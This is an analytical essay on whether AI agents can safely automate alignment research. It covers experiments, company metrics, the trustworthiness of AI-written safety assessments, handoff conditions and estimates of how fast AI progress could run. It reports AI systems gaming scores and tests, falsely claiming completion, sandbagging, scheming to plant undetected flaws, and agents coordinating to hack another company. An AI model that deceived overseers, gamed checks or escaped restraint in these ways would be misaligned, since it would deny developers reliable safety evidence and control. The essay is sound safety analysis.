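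The comparison is uneven, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct one. The human researchers couldn't see a result and improve on it, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the best of many noisy scores also overstates how good the winner is. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of three points, the top score would still be about eight points too high. Noise can't explain a gap of 57 points on jailbreaks, but the chance to iterate might explain a good part of it. All nine human ideas for reward hacking and social bias scored zero, but a researcher who saw that one benchmark hadn't moved, or that the model had become worse at mathematics, might have fixed the problem the next day.

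The price difference is harder to dispute. At about $4 per agent-hour, running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the GPUs. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, so eight hours of work on a single idea cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents do better with a human idea to start from. Agents did about equally well in the 30 runs where they started with one and the 30 where they chose their own direction. That is some evidence against writing research agendas now for AI systems to continue later, at least on problems that already have good tests. But both groups had read the same human literature and relied on it heavily. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods had the model generate non-sycophantic answers for its own training, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. When the researchers removed the literature survey from a sycophancy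 run, the headroom closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they ran each version only once. On a failure that nobody has written about, the agents would have much less research to draw on.

The most important case for takeoff is a weaker model correcting a stronger one. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried over 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap with only about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 closes 72%. But Petri supplied the score that Sonnet was trying to raise, so here Petri could not serve as an independent check. Automated audits can also miss serious problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a version of a model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated cyberattack,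 although Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations had detected no severe misalignment in it.

A monitor caught the agents cheating 39 times among 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of these became a reported result, but the monitor could miss subtler errors.

Other scored problems have given similar results. Jengar (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*, reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97% in an earlier Anthropic experiment, on a task where human researchers scored 23%. *ReSI* (October 2026) extends the approach to repeated rounds of safety training. It uses automated experiments to search for training suited to a model's particular weaknesses, and every update has to pass the same fixed test before the next round.

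### Open questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to test AI agents on research that, like much safety research, has no leaderboard. The researchers gave an agent a central question from a paper that was not yet public, so it couldn't look up the answer. The paper's own authors, who had spent months on the question, then graded what the agent wrote as if it were a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

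One of the two questions, from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was how the personas a language model can adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as in the August study. Each had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and a separate GPU budget.

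The engineering went well. The agents read the literature, repaired crashing GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one bug, in the software that ran the agents. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a question beforehand about how the agents might fail, nine expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The graders still firmly rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

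The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the graders' own early ideas, but tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped them too quickly. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours. It spent the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000 budgets.

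A copy of the model reviewed the agents' papers, and across fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended accepting one. It raised many of the objections that the human graders later raised, but buried them among minor ones. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have redesigned the experiments.

The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, which could have affected how they designed the test and interpreted the results. They also required each agent to submit a paper, so an agent could not report that it had found nothing worth publishing. On the other hand, they gave the agents an extra day, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when they repeated one of the experiments with it. They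 plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5, and the conclusion could change quickly.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (October 30, 2026) reports a similar weakness in agents that build benchmarks. People were still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas. The agents were also poor at finding reward hacks, cases where a system has exploited its scoring. The August study relied on people for this same work of building benchmarks that are hard to game.

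### What the companies measure

AI companies have begun to publish some of what they know about how their researchers use agents. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates the company's research tasks on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task (AL4) means doing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 (doing large pieces of a task under close direction) or above, and none had reached AL5.

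*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then examined how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level, which means Claude rated its own contribution. The 26% covers all AI R&D, so the figure for safety research could be well above or below it.

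No outsider has verified the index, although Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators. An earlier outside review suggests they would be useful. In May 2026, METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated R&D and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought showed little about the overall risk because of its sample size, its question framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

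OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it now had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system still needs substantial direction. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by its research staff, but high-level planning was only a minimal part of their output.

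OpenAI used an automated classifier to decide whether its agents had succeeded, and counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. That is a sensible way to compute a success rate, but it excludes questions like those Kirgis and colleagues posed, where experts have to judge success. The success rates therefore probably describe the part of research where agents do best. Like Anthropic's, they are also unverified.

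Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes a similar divide. Anthropic thinks Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is still far behind them in the judgment needed to choose goals. Because companies have a commercial reason to make their models look capable, I give more weight to what they concede about planning and judgment than to the headline percentages.

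### Why success follows a score

Opus 4.8 succeeded in one study and failed in the other, so a general lack of ability can't explain the failure. The studies differed in several ways, including how many agents worked together and what software they used. The most plausible reason for the different results is that only one study had a score.

An agent that can score its results doesn't need good judgment about ideas. If one method in 150 works well, half-hour trials will find it, and the 149 failures do little harm. Without a score, someone has to read 150 write-ups and be good enough to recognize the right one. At two hours each, the reading takes 300 hours, or nearly two months of full-time work. An agent can also use a score to tell how far it still has to go. The personas agent had no score and stopped exploring after five hours.

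Training probably widens the gap. Developers use reinforcement learning to reward models for good results, which is easiest when a program can check those results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that this training may make AI systems better at capabilities research than at alignment research. A reliable AI judge of research quality could change this, because developers could use its verdicts as rewards. The AI reviewer in the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues rejected both bad papers, but it never reviewed a good one, so the experiments don't show whether it can tell good papers from bad ones.

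Agents can now do most of the work of surveying literature, writing and debugging experiment code, running the experiments, and searching for training methods that do well on an existing test. People still have to choose the question, decide what evidence would answer it, and notice when to abandon an approach. AI systems are therefore taking over empirical work, whose results an experiment or benchmark can score, before conceptual work, which only argument can settle. The questions that Kirgis and colleagues used fall in between, since answering them takes experiments but only an expert can judge the answer. None of these studies tested purely conceptual work, such as working out how people could supervise a system that knows far more than they do. Agents that struggle with the in-between questions probably would not do well on conceptual ones, but that is an extrapolation.

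This changes the earlier estimate of how much AI labor devalues present work. If the window opened with today's agents, most of the 5,000 researcher-years in the model would go to problems that have a score. Human work on those problems would lose most of its value, and work on other problems would lose much less.

Even scored work may get slower as trials take longer. A half-hour trial can show whether a small model flatters its users, but Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only after a model has worked as an agent for days. In 48 hours, an agent could run up to 96 half-hour trials in sequence but only one two-day trial.

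## Can safety research done by AI systems be trusted?

To decide whether the next AI system is safe to build and use, someone has to read the research and judge whether to believe it, because no score can settle the question.

Suppose a developer gives its agents this question about a new model. The agents might lack the skill to answer it convincingly, even after a thousand experiments. They might try their best but write a persuasive report with a mistake that nobody notices. Or they might be scheming and include the mistake deliberately. UK AISI lists much the same three failures in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*.

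Lack of skill is the least dangerous of these problems, because the developer at least knows that it has no answer. Ordinary preparation can also reduce it a lot. Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback, and that AI systems do better at tasks developers have specifically worked on. A team can start on this now by collecting examples and building tools.

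None of that helps with mistakes nobody notices, and a more skillful agent may make them more convincing. People need better ways of checking for these mistakes, and could practice by planting errors in a body of research and counting how many the reviewers find. Scheming is harder to catch because the AI is working against the reviewer. In Carlsmith's example, a code review that catches an employee's innocent bugs may miss one that the employee has deliberately hidden. People therefore also need evidence about the AI's motives, and limits on what it can do if that evidence is wrong.

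A developer can also mistake scheming for a lack of skill. A scheming AI might deliberately hold back its best work, which researchers call *sandbagging*, and the developer would naturally respond by training a more capable model. That would be one of the worst responses, because a more capable scheming AI would be more dangerous.

### How an honest AI could mislead

UK AISI asks what could still go wrong if the AI systems doing the research are skilled enough and not scheming. In its scenario, people confirm that Agent 0 is not scheming, then use many copies of it to research the alignment of Agent 1. This research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. The assessment might be a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that an AI system is safe enough for a given use. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys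 Agent 1, which then helps research the alignment of Agent 2, and so on.

Researchers can't directly measure whether an advanced AI is trustworthy by putting it where it could do serious harm and waiting to see whether it does. They have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, signals inside the model, or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about the real system. For example, if a model answers a thousand test questions honestly, that is relevant to whether it would admit that a month of its own research had failed, but researchers have to judge how relevant.

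UK AISI calls such judgments "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". They have no clear criteria for a good answer, and human judgment about them is systematically flawed. Many fuzzy tasks are harmless. Nobody can fully specify what makes something a picture of a bus, but people recognize one reliably, so they can train an AI to do it. But if people are consistently wrong about a task, training on their ratings teaches the AI to make the errors they approve of, so the errors left after training are the ones reviewers miss.

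Human researchers also want approval and make mistakes, but UK AISI expects AI mistakes to be harder to spot, partly because they may not resemble human ones. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model that it is being tested. A person would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. Agents also produce far more research than people do, so reviewers will feel pressure to skim. And a solution for superintelligence might depend on concepts that no human has, or on patterns learned from more data than anyone could read, in which case reviewers might not understand the argument well enough to find its flaws.

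Current models sometimes present failure as success, which would be a problem in safety research. UK AISI cites developers' figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But the tasks were extreme, and UK AISI accepts that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Its claim that hidden errors will be more common in AI research than in human research rests on reasoning about how training works, not on these figures.

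Errors of judgment in science are often tolerable because later work corrects them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible medium, the aether. This belief lasted for decades but did little harm, and physicists abandoned it after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. But an overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone found the error, and it might then be too late to correct it. This is much less of a worry with today's systems, whose mistakes people can usually survive and study, than with an agent that could do irreversible damage.

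The problem also grows as agents take over more of the process. People chose the tests in the August 2026 experiment on ten alignment failures. If agents design the tests as well, a subtle flaw in one test will affect all the research optimized to score well on it.

### Ten papers that agree

Even if every paper is correct, an assessment based on them can be badly wrong. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is scheming. Its AI agents write ten papers, each describing a different test. A model that isn't scheming always passes, while a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each test. The new model passes all ten.

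If the tests are independent, a scheming model would manage this only once in 1,024 attempts. The chance that the new model is scheming drops from 20% to about 0.02%, or one in 4,100, and the developer goes ahead.

But all ten papers assume that the model can't tell when someone is testing it. Say there is a 10% chance that this is false, and that a scheming model would then behave well and pass everything. Its chance of passing all ten tests is now

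0.1 + 0.9 × (1/1,024) ≈ 10.1%

instead of 0.1%. The chance that the new model is scheming is about 2.5%, or one in 41, which is a hundred times what the developer believed. No single paper needs to contain a false result. The developer's mistake was to count the papers as ten separate pieces of evidence.

More papers of the same kind barely help. Another 90 passes would lower the figure from 2.46% to 2.44%, while a single study that cut the chance of the shared flaw from 10% to 1% would lower it to 0.27%. Noticing what the first ten papers have in common is therefore much more useful here than having an agent write a hundred papers overnight.

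In UK AISI's own version, ten papers all rely on one theory of how AI models behave. Agents with the same weights and training are likely to share blind spots, reviewers have biases in common, and whole fields share methods. Using another company's model to write some of the papers would address only the blind spots that come from the agents. Having an agent pick out the few most important papers doesn't help much either, because people then have to trust its choice. Some links between papers will be obvious, such as a shared tool, and safety engineers already have methods for mapping these. The dangerous links are the ones nobody has thought of, and they can appear suddenly. For instance, if a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that ruled this out fails at the same time.

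### Checking the work and checking the worker

Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone judging the accuracy of a string theory textbook can check its claims or ask who wrote and reviewed it. People usually do some of both. For example, a detective believes a suspect's detailed, consistent alibi partly because few people could invent one, so the same alibi from a superintelligence would be very weak evidence.

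For research at the level of top human experts, the obvious check is to have human experts read it. Carlsmith thinks this could help a lot, since people already judge each other's research this way. But readers usually know that a human colleague is trying to do good work, and they may not know this about an AI. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is any good, so it isn't clear whose approval should count.

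AI systems can help people review this research. In *scalable oversight*, people use AI to extend their ability to judge, for example by splitting a large question into small ones or by having two AI systems argue opposite sides. Carlsmith doubts that this works without limit. A crowd of untrained online workers probably couldn't assess new work in string theory, however well AI systems debated it for them. But checking expert-level research is much easier than checking superhuman research.

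UK AISI raises a more specific problem. Debate and similar methods rely on people's answers to small questions combining as simply as steps in a proof. In a safety assessment, the answers are probabilities that depend on one another, so a judge could correctly approve each of the ten papers above and still underestimate the danger a hundredfold. Researchers would need a version of debate that exposes shared assumptions, and UK AISI doesn't think a satisfactory one exists.

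When people can't judge an AI's output, they have to rely more on what they know about the AI. Carlsmith describes this as a question of how behavior generalizes. Suppose people can check physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level 3. They could also train an AI to imitate a researcher whose judgment they trust, or examine its internal workings for signs of what it is trying to do. If they could see that it was honestly trying its best, they would have some reason to rely on research they couldn't assess directly.

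Such evidence has gaps. A scheming AI would do well on level 2 because people were watching. Even an honest AI learns only what its training rewards. UK AISI gives the example of training a model to predict the results of honesty tests, in the hope that it will then design good new ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model has learned to predict something other than honesty.

### Empirical work first

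How much these gaps matter depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about empirical alignment work because it resembles biology or physics, where experiments and mathematics have helped experts reach agreement. Conceptual work has a worse record of producing agreement, and philosophers and futurists can disagree for decades. Some alignment research is conceptual, including work on threat models, overall strategy and safety cases.

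Carlsmith proposes automating empirical safety research first. Thousands of expert-level automated researchers could test different forms of debate, study how behavior generalizes, and develop tools for reading a model's internal workings, which would give people stronger methods for checking conceptual research. He expects the full path to superintelligence to need conceptual advances that no experiment can confirm in time. But he is "cautiously optimistic" that people can build an alignment MVP, the expert-level automated researcher at the center of his plan, without major advances of this kind.

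On this point, Carlsmith's view is in tension with UK AISI's. He acknowledges that a safety case for the MVP is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. The ten-papers mistake happens at this step. So under his plan, people must get at least one difficult piece of conceptual work right before they have an AI they can trust to help with it. They may be able to do this for an early agent of modest ability whose behavior they understand reasonably well, but it will get harder with each generation, as the evidence grows and more of it comes from agents.

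Commercial pressure should help somewhat, because companies that want to sell AI for drug discovery or business strategy also need to judge work that has no simple score, and they will spend heavily on the problem. But Carlsmith cautions that a company can repeat a failed training run, while it may not get another try after a flawed safety case. He adds that the commercial solutions might arrive late in takeoff, or only with models powerful enough to be more likely to scheme.

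A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests that capabilities research might be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, because its progress eventually shows up in things like revenue and chip production. If so, no amount of effort on automating alignment research would close the gap, which is a reason to hold capabilities back as well as to automate safety research.

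Carlsmith thinks developers could handle the risk of scheming in several ways. The first AI systems able to do this research might not be schemers. In April 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, and if capable successors arrive soon, they may be similar. Developers could also give AI systems short, limited tasks that don't require long-term goals. If scheming appears, they could try to detect it and train differently to prevent it. As a last resort, they could use a schemer's research anyway, provided that they can check it thoroughly, get the AI to do its best work and block its other dangerous options. Carlsmith finds this frightening and would first look for another plan, such as slowing down. If developers did use a schemer's research, he would trust its empirical work more than its conceptual work, and would want the research used to get to AI systems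 that aren't scheming.

Carlsmith has met people who believe that any AI doing science at the level of the best humans would scheme by default, because it would start to reflect on what it really wants. He doesn't try to refute them, but notes that their view implies strong predictions about how much science AI systems can do without scheming. Researchers may be able to test these predictions as agents improve.

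He thinks safe automation needs good enough evaluation, some answer to scheming, and enough resources, and that failure on any of them is plausible.

### Conditions for handoff

While people supervise the research, they can correct some of their own mistakes, but they lose most of that ability after handoff. The draft post *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. For example, a company might rely entirely on an AI's assessment that a model is safe but still let its board decide whether to release it.

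Carlsmith contrasts the alignment MVP with a milestone proposed by Joshua Clymer, an AI that people trust to replace human safety researchers. In a *one-time handoff*, this AI receives the whole job of building safe superintelligence. In an *iterated handoff*, it only has to build and vet a somewhat more capable successor, which then does the same. A developer could also use the AI as an *advisor* that investigates whether to hand off the work at all, perhaps to itself. An advisor could review the evidence before each step of an iterated handoff. But people would still need other grounds for believing an advisor's opinion of its own reliability, because that opinion is only as reliable as the advisor.

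A sensible standard for handing safety research over to AI systems is whether doing so is safer than keeping people in charge. To meet it, the systems must be at least as capable as the people they replace in every respect that matters for the job. They must also be at least as trustworthy, meaning that they will keep behaving as safely as they did in tests.

Capability is the easier condition to check. A developer can watch the agents work alongside its staff for several months, or train a model on data that excludes safety research from, say, 2024 and 2025 and see whether it rediscovers the main results. Trust is harder to check because the job may be far longer and more complex than any test. An AI that behaves well for a week may not behave well through the equivalent of ten years of research, during which it may change its views or face questions nobody anticipated. In an iterated handoff,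 each step is smaller, so the tests can resemble the job more closely, but the agents themselves will run more and more of the tests.

Human oversight may also provide less assurance than it appears to. If a company's agents finish 10,000 research tasks a day and a person needs ten minutes to review each one, the company needs more than 200 full-time reviewers. With 20, it checks less than a tenth of the work, so it has handed off most of its safety research to the agents without deciding to.

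In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt says that the AI at the moment of handoff, which he calls "deference", should be only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate safety research and strategy. As a rough target, he suggests systems that match top human experts in research ability and judgment and apply themselves about as seriously. He argues that less capable systems are less likely to scheme, are easier to oversee during training and testing, and would do less damage if stolen or misused.

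A more capable AI would work faster, but Greenblatt doesn't think the extra speed is worth the extra risk. Suppose people need four months to prepare a handoff, and the AI then has to do 20 months' worth of human work. The whole process takes five months if the AI works at 20 times human speed, and just over four if it works at 500 times. The first AI can also decide later to hand over to a more capable one, after studying the question more thoroughly than people could. He also worries that developers will cite safety as a reason to keep scaling while they put off working out how to hand over responsibly.

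The AI doesn't have to be perfect. Greenblatt hopes for what he calls a "Basin of Good Deference", in which an AI is aligned and wise enough at the start to make its successors more so. He thinks that if the handoff begins well inside this basin, the chance that the AI manages the remaining risks is perhaps more than 90%, even with a lead of only a month or so over rivals and other outside dangers. He says it is unclear how the basin works, how hard it is to reach or whether it exists. His estimate also assumes that developers have already dealt with scheming and anything else that would make tests of behavior misleading, which is a large part of the problem.

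A weakness of the advice to stay near the minimum, which he recognizes, is that nobody knows where the minimum is. Good judgment in areas with little data might require an AI that learns as efficiently as the best people. Such an AI could train on far more experience than anyone gets in a lifetime and might quickly become superhuman in many areas. In that case, a system just good enough to trust with the job would already be extremely powerful.

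A developer that is running out of time might not be able to meet all these conditions. Greenblatt, commenting on *Types of Handoff to AIs*, says it may well be right to hand over trust while there is still a serious chance that the AI systems are scheming, because the alternatives are worse. This judgment is about a desperate situation, and a developer could easily misuse it to excuse carelessness.

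### The last alignment task

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, objects that fully automated alignment research is a contradiction in terms. Once people stop contributing, the system they have started is either aligned with humanity or not. Building the final automated researcher is therefore "the last bit of alignment work we do", and people have to get it right themselves. He allows one possible exception: an AI that could faithfully simulate human beings and so, in a sense, keep consulting them. Nobody can build that now.

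Conitzer doubts that people can do this last piece of work well when they don't agree on what they are trying to prevent. At an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI in October 2026, he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions for letting AI systems design their own successors. The suggestions ranged from fixing security holes to preventing the AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that the members had very different futures in mind. Some imagined a stronger version of today's AI, others an AI that runs its own factories, and others one whose thinking no human could follow.

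Events in 2026 lend his view some support. AI companies' own agents took unauthorized actions, including hacking into other organizations' systems, and he isn't sure that anyone clearly foresaw such failures.

The reply draws on Carlsmith's case for the alignment MVP. An AI that does research at the level of a human expert is probably much easier to align than a superintelligence, so the last task left to people is much smaller than the one they would otherwise face. People can compare the AI's work with their own, test it on questions whose answers they know, and follow most of its reasoning. It is also less able to fool them. If they keep supervising it, building it isn't their last contribution.

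Conitzer agrees that getting some help from capable AI is a good idea and has little objection to that supervised version, but he doubts that supervision will stay meaningful. A judge may hesitate to disagree with an opaque program that has labeled a defendant "high-risk", and people would find it even harder to overrule a superhuman AI arguing that its even more capable successor was safe. If companies start the process anyway, he would rather they had automated alignment research than not, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary" approach.

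For a full handoff, the reply makes the last task easier, but the first AI still has to be aligned well enough for its successors to stay aligned. Suppose each generation has a 5% chance of picking up a serious flaw, and every later generation inherits it. After ten generations, the chance that no generation has picked up a flaw is about 60%. If each generation also has a 90% chance of finding and repairing a flaw it inherited, the chance that any given generation is flawed settles at about 5%, however long the chain becomes. Greenblatt's basin depends on a repair process like this. It could work for honest mistakes, but a scheming generation would have a strong reason to leave the flaw in place, so people would have to rule out scheming before handing over the work.

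## How long will the window last, and can it be lengthened?

Ruling out scheming takes time, as does every other check that should come before a handoff. How much time people get depends on the range of AI capability that the window covers and on how fast AI moves through it:

length of the window = width of the range ÷ pace of progress

The window lasts while AI systems are capable enough to do useful safety research but can still be restrained. If that range of capability equals two years of progress at today's pace, AI will take two years to pass through it at that pace, or about ten weeks if progress becomes ten times as fast. People can lengthen the window by slowing AI progress, or they can widen the range by getting useful research out of weaker systems or learning to restrain stronger ones.

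### What opens the window and what closes it

The window lasts roughly as long as AI systems are in Carlsmith's "sweet spot", useful enough to improve safety greatly but unable to disempower humanity. Better precautions can extend that range to more capable systems. For example, a model that could copy itself out of a badly secured data center might be unable to escape a well-secured one.

Carlsmith calls the range above the sweet spot's upper edge the "spicy zone". AI systems there are capable of disempowering humanity, but they might still do good safety work if they have no wish to take over. People in the spicy zone depend entirely on the systems' motives, whereas in the sweet spot they can be wrong about those motives and survive.

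Of Carlsmith's two feedback loops, the capabilities loop raises the pace in the formula and the safety loop raises the upper edge. For example, agents might find security holes in a company's servers, which the company then fixes before it trains a stronger model. If each generation of AI helps people restrain the next, the window stays open as long as the safety loop keeps up with the capabilities loop.

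Carlsmith discusses three basic reasons why the safety loop might fail. People might be unable to evaluate the safety work that AI systems produce. The systems might sabotage safety work while helping with everything else. Or any system capable enough to help might already have "dangerous rogue options", meaning ways to seize power, in which case the sweet spot wouldn't exist.

He takes all three seriously but thinks none is decisive. Some safety work is fairly easy to check, and sabotage succeeds only if a system attempts it and reviewers miss it. As for rogue options, safety jobs differ in how much capability they need, and a system can find software bugs or run experiments on small models without being able to defeat humanity.

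The events of 2026 suggest that the sweet spot exists but may be narrow. Claude agents could already do useful safety research on problems where results could be scored, and people could still shut them down. But in July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, supposed to be working in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that in 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), a swarm with similar motives and greater ability could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He gave no method for this estimate. Such a botnet would not end human control, but people would have great trouble restraining the swarm.

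### When safety work is needed most

Some writers use the term *safety tax* for the share of effort that developers must spend on safety to keep risk acceptable. According to one argument, this tax peaks at mild to moderate superintelligence, shortly after AI systems overtake people.

The tax is fairly low for systems about as smart as people. Such a system would struggle to build its own power base, and it could hardly set up a leading AI laboratory in secret, given the computing power it would need. It might instead hide inside an existing company and steer the research, but the company can look for this and has far more power than the system. Strong superintelligence could do much more damage, but the tax may have fallen again by the time it is built. AI systems would probably have worked out much of the general theory of how to supervise minds more capable than their supervisors, and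 developers would know more about which designs are safe.

Capabilities research is most likely to run far ahead of safety research between the point when AI systems surpass people and the arrival of strong superintelligence, when the systems are already dangerous and the theory is still immature. Before AI systems surpass people, developers can automate both kinds of research only at human speed, so neither gets very far ahead. Strong superintelligence could probably do either kind well, so the balance would depend mainly on how developers divided their computing power.

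If this is right, safety labor is needed most near the upper edge of the sweet spot or just beyond it, where people are least able to check the work. AI systems in the window should then put much of their effort into the next generation, for example by developing ways to supervise systems smarter than themselves. People would also need to prepare rivals and governments to accept a high safety tax together, since a company that accepts it alone falls behind. Developers still can't neglect the early systems, because those pose the first serious risk and nobody can fix it later.

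The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the tax falls after its peak. This depends on safety methods carrying over to new designs, and on AI systems eventually becoming good at questions no experiment can settle. Today's agents are much worse at such questions than at scored problems. If that gap persists, the tax might keep rising well beyond moderate superintelligence.

### Estimates of the pace

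In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that better software alone could plausibly keep accelerating AI progress, even if the supply of chips stopped growing. They wanted strong guardrails in place before that happened. Both later co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* with Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), which includes an estimate of how fast the acceleration could be.

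The estimate depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling of research effort eventually doubles the efficiency of AI software one and a half times. Once AI systems do all the research, more efficient software means more AI researchers on the same chips, so progress speeds up if *r* is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, based on historical data. If *r* stays in that range and nothing else slows progress, they find that progress becomes ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half of full automation.

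This can be turned into a rough length for the window. With a constant *r* above 1, the pace follows a simple curve:

pace = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6 × years since full automation)

The pace is 1 (today's) at full automation and 10 after 18 months. The table shows how long sweet spots of different widths last on this curve.

| Width, in years of progress at today's pace | No acceleration | Opens at full automation | Opens 18 months later |
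|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 months | 9 months | 4 weeks |
| 2 years | 24 months | 14 months | 6 weeks |
| 4 years | 48 months | 18 months | 8 weeks |

When progress accelerates like this, widening the sweet spot from one year to four only doubles the window, while opening the window 18 months earlier makes it about ten times as long. The scenario in the last column is a real possibility, because AI systems are learning to do work that can be scored, including much of capabilities research, before they learn to do safety research that needs judgment. Work that makes AI useful for safety research sooner could therefore matter more than an equal amount of work on restraining stronger systems.

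The curve can't hold for long, since it reaches infinity after 20 months. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth like this requires the *generation time*, the time it takes one AI system to produce the next, to shrink rapidly towards zero. For example, if the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into a single year. This can't happen if every generation takes at least a month. Ord expects the most explosive period to end when developers can't shorten the generation time any further.

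Chan and colleagues note that training a frontier model can take three months or more. As long as that holds, no new generation would arrive during a four-week window. But slow training does not guarantee a long window. If each model is much more capable than the last, one too weak to help much with safety could be followed three months later by one too strong to restrain, and the window would never open. Ord similarly worries that large jumps between releases would leave society no chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful AI. Developers might also get around long training runs by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained.

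Limited computing power might also slow AI progress. Researchers test new ideas on small models, and it isn't clear how well the results predict what will work on the largest ones. If experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when developers also have more computing power for training. In that case, capabilities would level off if that computing power stopped growing, and anyone who could limit it could lengthen the window.

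Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether the feedback loop could already sustain itself, with no growth in staff or chips. They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They roughly calculate that for the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. That works out to about 9% per point over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. A gain of 15% per point would require a more than ninefold increase over the same range, and Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

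This suggests that the "no acceleration" column was still the best guide for the period studied, although it doesn't give a length for the window. The column may become less reliable, because the gain per point appears to be rising. Amodei, who sees more of Anthropic's internal data than outsiders do, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build AI.

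An acceleration could also stop partway. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI systems make one of them almost free. The cost of training falls by about half, but further improvements to that process can barely reduce it more. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". It might carry AI through half of the sweet spot in a few weeks and leave people months to work in the other half.

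Chan and colleagues see some hope in uneven progress, since AI systems might become superhuman in narrow fields such as hacking and mathematics long before they do in general. That would give society more time to adapt. But superhuman hacking could also shorten the window, because an AI system would need that skill to escape the servers where people can restrain it.

Forecasters have been more cautious than these models. In a small METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute, meaning computing power combined with algorithmic efficiency, would triple its growth rate by 2029. Superforecasters, who have strong prediction records, gave 8%. Both groups answered before AI use inside the companies rose sharply in 2026.

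### Decades of work in three months

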